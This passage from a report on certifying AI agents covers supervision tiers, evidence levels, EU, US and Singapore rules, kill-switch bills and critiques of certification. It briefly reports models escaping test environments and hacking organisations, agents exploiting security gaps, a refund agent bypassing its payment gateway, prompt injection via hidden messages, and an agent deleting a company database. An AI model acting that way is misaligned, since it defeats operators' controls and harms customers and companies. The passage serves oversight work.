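The tiers run from T0, an agent that can only make suggestions, to T4, one that acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. An agent's tier depends on how people supervise it in practice. At T2, a person approves every material action. If the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, whatever its settings. They suggest measuring reflexive approval with planted errors, as the shop does with wrong refunds.

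They set nine requirements for a profile system. Each profile must identify one deployment and the exact conditions of the claim, using terms that two companies would apply in the same way to similar agents. The cost should rise with the risk. A reader must be able to trace each entry to its source, software must be able to read the profile, and signatures must tie it to its issuer and evidence. The system must distinguish changes that void a profile from those that require some retesting and those that require none. It must also accept any software that follows the rules, and agents built on a shared platform must be able to inherit the platform's guarantees.

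The last requirement matters to a bank with thousands of agents. The platform can have its own profile, which states the most that any agent on it may do, and each agent's profile refers to it. This saves a lot of work, but if one agent breaks the platform's limit, every profile that depends on that limit becomes void.

A **floor** is a minimum standard that an agent must meet to get the profile. For an agent that triages alerts about financial crime, Hsu and colleagues' floors include no invented facts in a draft report and no *attempted* prohibited action, such as contacting a customer. Counting attempts reveals a model that would do damage if a control failed. But the shop's model wrongly proposes a large refund in 1 run of 2,000. If attempts counted, the agent would have an 86% chance of passing a test of 300 runs and less than a 1% chance of passing one of 10,000, even if the gateway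 refused every bad proposal, so testing more thoroughly would make the shop less likely to get its profile. For this agent, the floor should count payments that get through, with attempts reported separately.

Each entry in the profile has one of five grades of evidence: measured, checked against the live settings, taken from a signed document, attested by a named owner, or absent. The profile as a whole then has one of three levels.

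| Level | What happens | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | Software compiles the company's documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent | The company believes it has deployed this |
| 2, validated | The company tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed in the company's tests |
| 3, verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the same tests | The same, from somebody outside the company |

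Tier, domain, actions and controls each get a level, and the headline is the lowest of the four:

L = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}

If an outside assessor has verified the gateway but the shop has only asserted that its employees read refund requests, the headline rating is Level 1. A separate mark shows that an assessor has also run the agent in a shared test environment with hidden tasks. The shared test allows comparison between companies but adds no assurance about how the agent behaves in production.

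A profile normally becomes void if the agent moves into a new domain, becomes able to take a more harmful class of action, loses a critical control, or gets a new model or runtime that could alter the behaviour tested. Lesser changes may only narrow the profile or require a partial retest. At the shop, changing the model or removing the $100 limit would void the profile. A revised returns policy might only require new tests of decisions under that policy.

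The list of such changes is machine-readable, so a company can enforce expiry automatically. Hsu and colleagues describe a bank whose agent presents a credential that refers to its profile. When the vendor ships a new model, the profile is suspended until a retest and the bank's risk committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day, but only if the bank learns of the change.

In both of the proposal's worked examples, a profile lasts at most one month. The refund agent handles about 300,000 complaints a month, so a month without a severe failure would show only that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. The shop's budget allows only 1 in 3.65 million. The profile would therefore have to rest on tests and proofs of the gateway. These are cheap to repeat every month, but monthly visits from an outside assessor would probably be expensive.

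An accurate profile may still describe weak controls, because Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of controls to the company and its regulators. The profile also does not cover fairness or whether cybersecurity is adequate. The method depends on different people classifying agents consistently, which Waghmare and Sufi's mismatched ratings give reason to doubt.

### What existing instruments require

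The EU AI Act is the only instrument here that imposes binding duties on companies for particular AI systems, and most of those duties do not yet apply. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts to 2 August 2028.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most sensitive uses, including hiring, the provider does this itself, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Remote biometric systems generally need assessment by an outside body unless the provider has fully applied recognised European standards. So even under binding law, most assessments would be no more independent than Hsu and colleagues' Level 2. A substantial modification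 requires a new assessment.

In the United States, federal guidance on agents is voluntary, and its terminology has changed. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", though the new term does not imply that a system is more intelligent than a person. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), which had "AI" in its name until 20 October, will adapt the US government's catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI. Two of its five proposed use cases cover single agents and groups of agents, but NIST has so far released an outline only for predictive AI. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) is also at an early stage. It supports industry standards, open protocols and research on agent identity, and will produce voluntary guidelines.

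The most concrete US text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They wrote it after several AI companies reported that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. It sets out ten practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they "may also apply to deployers".

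*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes federal guidance that agents should have only the access they need, network traffic should go through a monitored gateway, and operators should be able to end an agent's activity quickly. The agencies also advise companies to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in security settings. They warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents, and want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

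NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks its operator's limits or security measures. If the refund agent finds a hole in the gateway and pays $1,500 on its own, that is a control incident. The same payment doesn't count if a customer tricks the agent into it with a hidden message, because the agencies treat malicious text as an instruction. A shop that counted only control incidents would therefore miss most fraud.

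Organisations can already be certified under two voluntary standards, which cover different things. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI through its policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews. Certificates typically last three years, with yearly audits. Hsu and colleagues point out that this does not certify how any particular agent behaves. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is specific to agents. It covers security, safety, reliability and other topics, and combines yearly certification with quarterly technical tests. The company also arranges insurance for agents.

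Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Companies that follow it limit an agent's tools and autonomy in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and inform users. In July, the country's financial regulator and industry partners followed it with a reference model for finance. In that model, the runtime checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action and keeps a tamper-evident log.

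| Instrument | Status | Stopping | Records | Human decision | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A stop button or similar procedure | Automatic logs, usually kept for at least six months | People who can overrule the system | Tests against measures fixed in advance |
| NIST, NSA and CISA key practices | Voluntary | Rapid blocking, containment or termination | Collection and analysis of evidence | Executives involved in pauses and restarts | Attacks on the controls, drills, outside auditors |
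| NIST agent standards initiative | Voluntary, in development | No requirement yet | No requirement yet | No requirement yet | Research on security evaluations |
| NIST control overlays for agents | Proposed | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet | No text yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certificates | Nothing specific to agents | Event logs where the company decides it needs them | Roles and oversight that the company defines | Checks against the company's own criteria |
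| AIUC-1 | Voluntary, with certificates | Limits on unsafe tool calls, plans for failures | Logs of model activity | Review of high-risk outputs | Outside tests every quarter |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Voluntary | A way to take agents offline | Logging and monitoring | Approval at important checkpoints | Tests of whole tasks, tool use and compliance with policy |

None of these instruments sets a numerical reliability requirement for the refund agent. A company could meet every requirement in the table without knowing whether its gateway misses one in every 1,000 bad payments or one in a million. The United Nations University report recommends that regulators and public buyers require stronger assurance for riskier harnesses, which would at least tie the depth of the checks to the possible harm.

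### Kill-switch legislation

US politicians have concentrated on stopping the most powerful models. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that it covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. The Department of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

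The bill is not law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the newly elected Congress begins in January. If that fails, the bill lapses and someone has to reintroduce it. In the Senate, John Kennedy's bill would have left the switch with the companies, but Rand Paul blocked it in September, as Stan reports. According to the same article, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September directing state officials to pursue a kill switch for the most advanced models, with regular tests. The order does not itself require the shop to do anything.

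Stan also reports that experts doubt a switch would be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world that are built to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control them all.

The shop is far too small to be covered by the House bill, but an order against its model's provider could stop the refund agent in the middle of a run. The runtime would have to treat this like any other outage: hold new actions, settle payments with unknown outcomes, and pass open complaints to employees. Certification of the refund agent should therefore include a test in which the model becomes unavailable without warning. If the shop then switches to another provider's model, it will need a new certificate.

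### Do certificates make agents safer?

Critics object that certification rewards good paperwork. For example, a British Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors and concluded that preparing it had become a box-ticking exercise, weakened by the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

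Certificates can attract untrustworthy applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from it. An agent certificate that relies on the company's own documents could have the same effect. Live tests with minimum requirements are a better defence, because a well-written policy doesn't stop an agent from issuing an improper $1,500 refund.

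The complaint that certificates age quickly seems right. A company that changes its model every two months would go through 18 models during a three-year certificate. NIST (2026) reported a proof, extending Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. Hsu and colleagues accept that some risk remains between checks, even with short validity periods. The practical answer is to tie a certificate to a hash of the exact configuration and rerun the automated tests after every change. A three-year certificate can still be useful evidence about a company's management, but not about the agent it currently runs.

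The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and their factories cut pollution. The same three changes would work for audits of agents, but would require an organization to run the fund. Hsu and colleagues leave the rules for independent assessors to a later phase. Johnson reports a related complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known evaluators.

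Defenders of certification argue that insurers have a reason to demand honest certificates, because they pay when an agent fails. Promoters of Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic computer security, report that organisations with its controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. But careful organisations are also more likely to seek a certificate, so the controls may explain only part of the difference. Insurance for agents is too new to have a comparable record. Insurers also have little reason to test for failures that their policies exclude. For example, a policy might cover wrong refunds but not privacy breaches such as leaked addresses.

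Buyers can also create demand for safer agents. A supporter of the kill-switch bill, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. There is good evidence that procurement spreads standards. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found in 2014 that when Californian cities required green certification for public buildings, private developers in those cities adopted it more often. However, the study measured only how many buildings had the certificate. If a standard for agents were weak, wider adoption would mostly spread false confidence.

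The evidence for learning from incidents is stronger, but certificates account for only part of the benefit. In US commercial aviation, the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while airlines, manufacturers and regulators jointly studied accidents and incidents and agreed on fixes. New aircraft and regulations also contributed. OpenAI needed no certificate to introduce its 35-second stop for agents after an incident in which the automatic stop had failed. But a certificate that lists the exact components in use could help other companies learn from such a failure. When PocketOS lost its database to a single call that needed no confirmation, every other company whose agents could make that call had the same problem. A searchable register of certified configurations would have shown which companies to warn.
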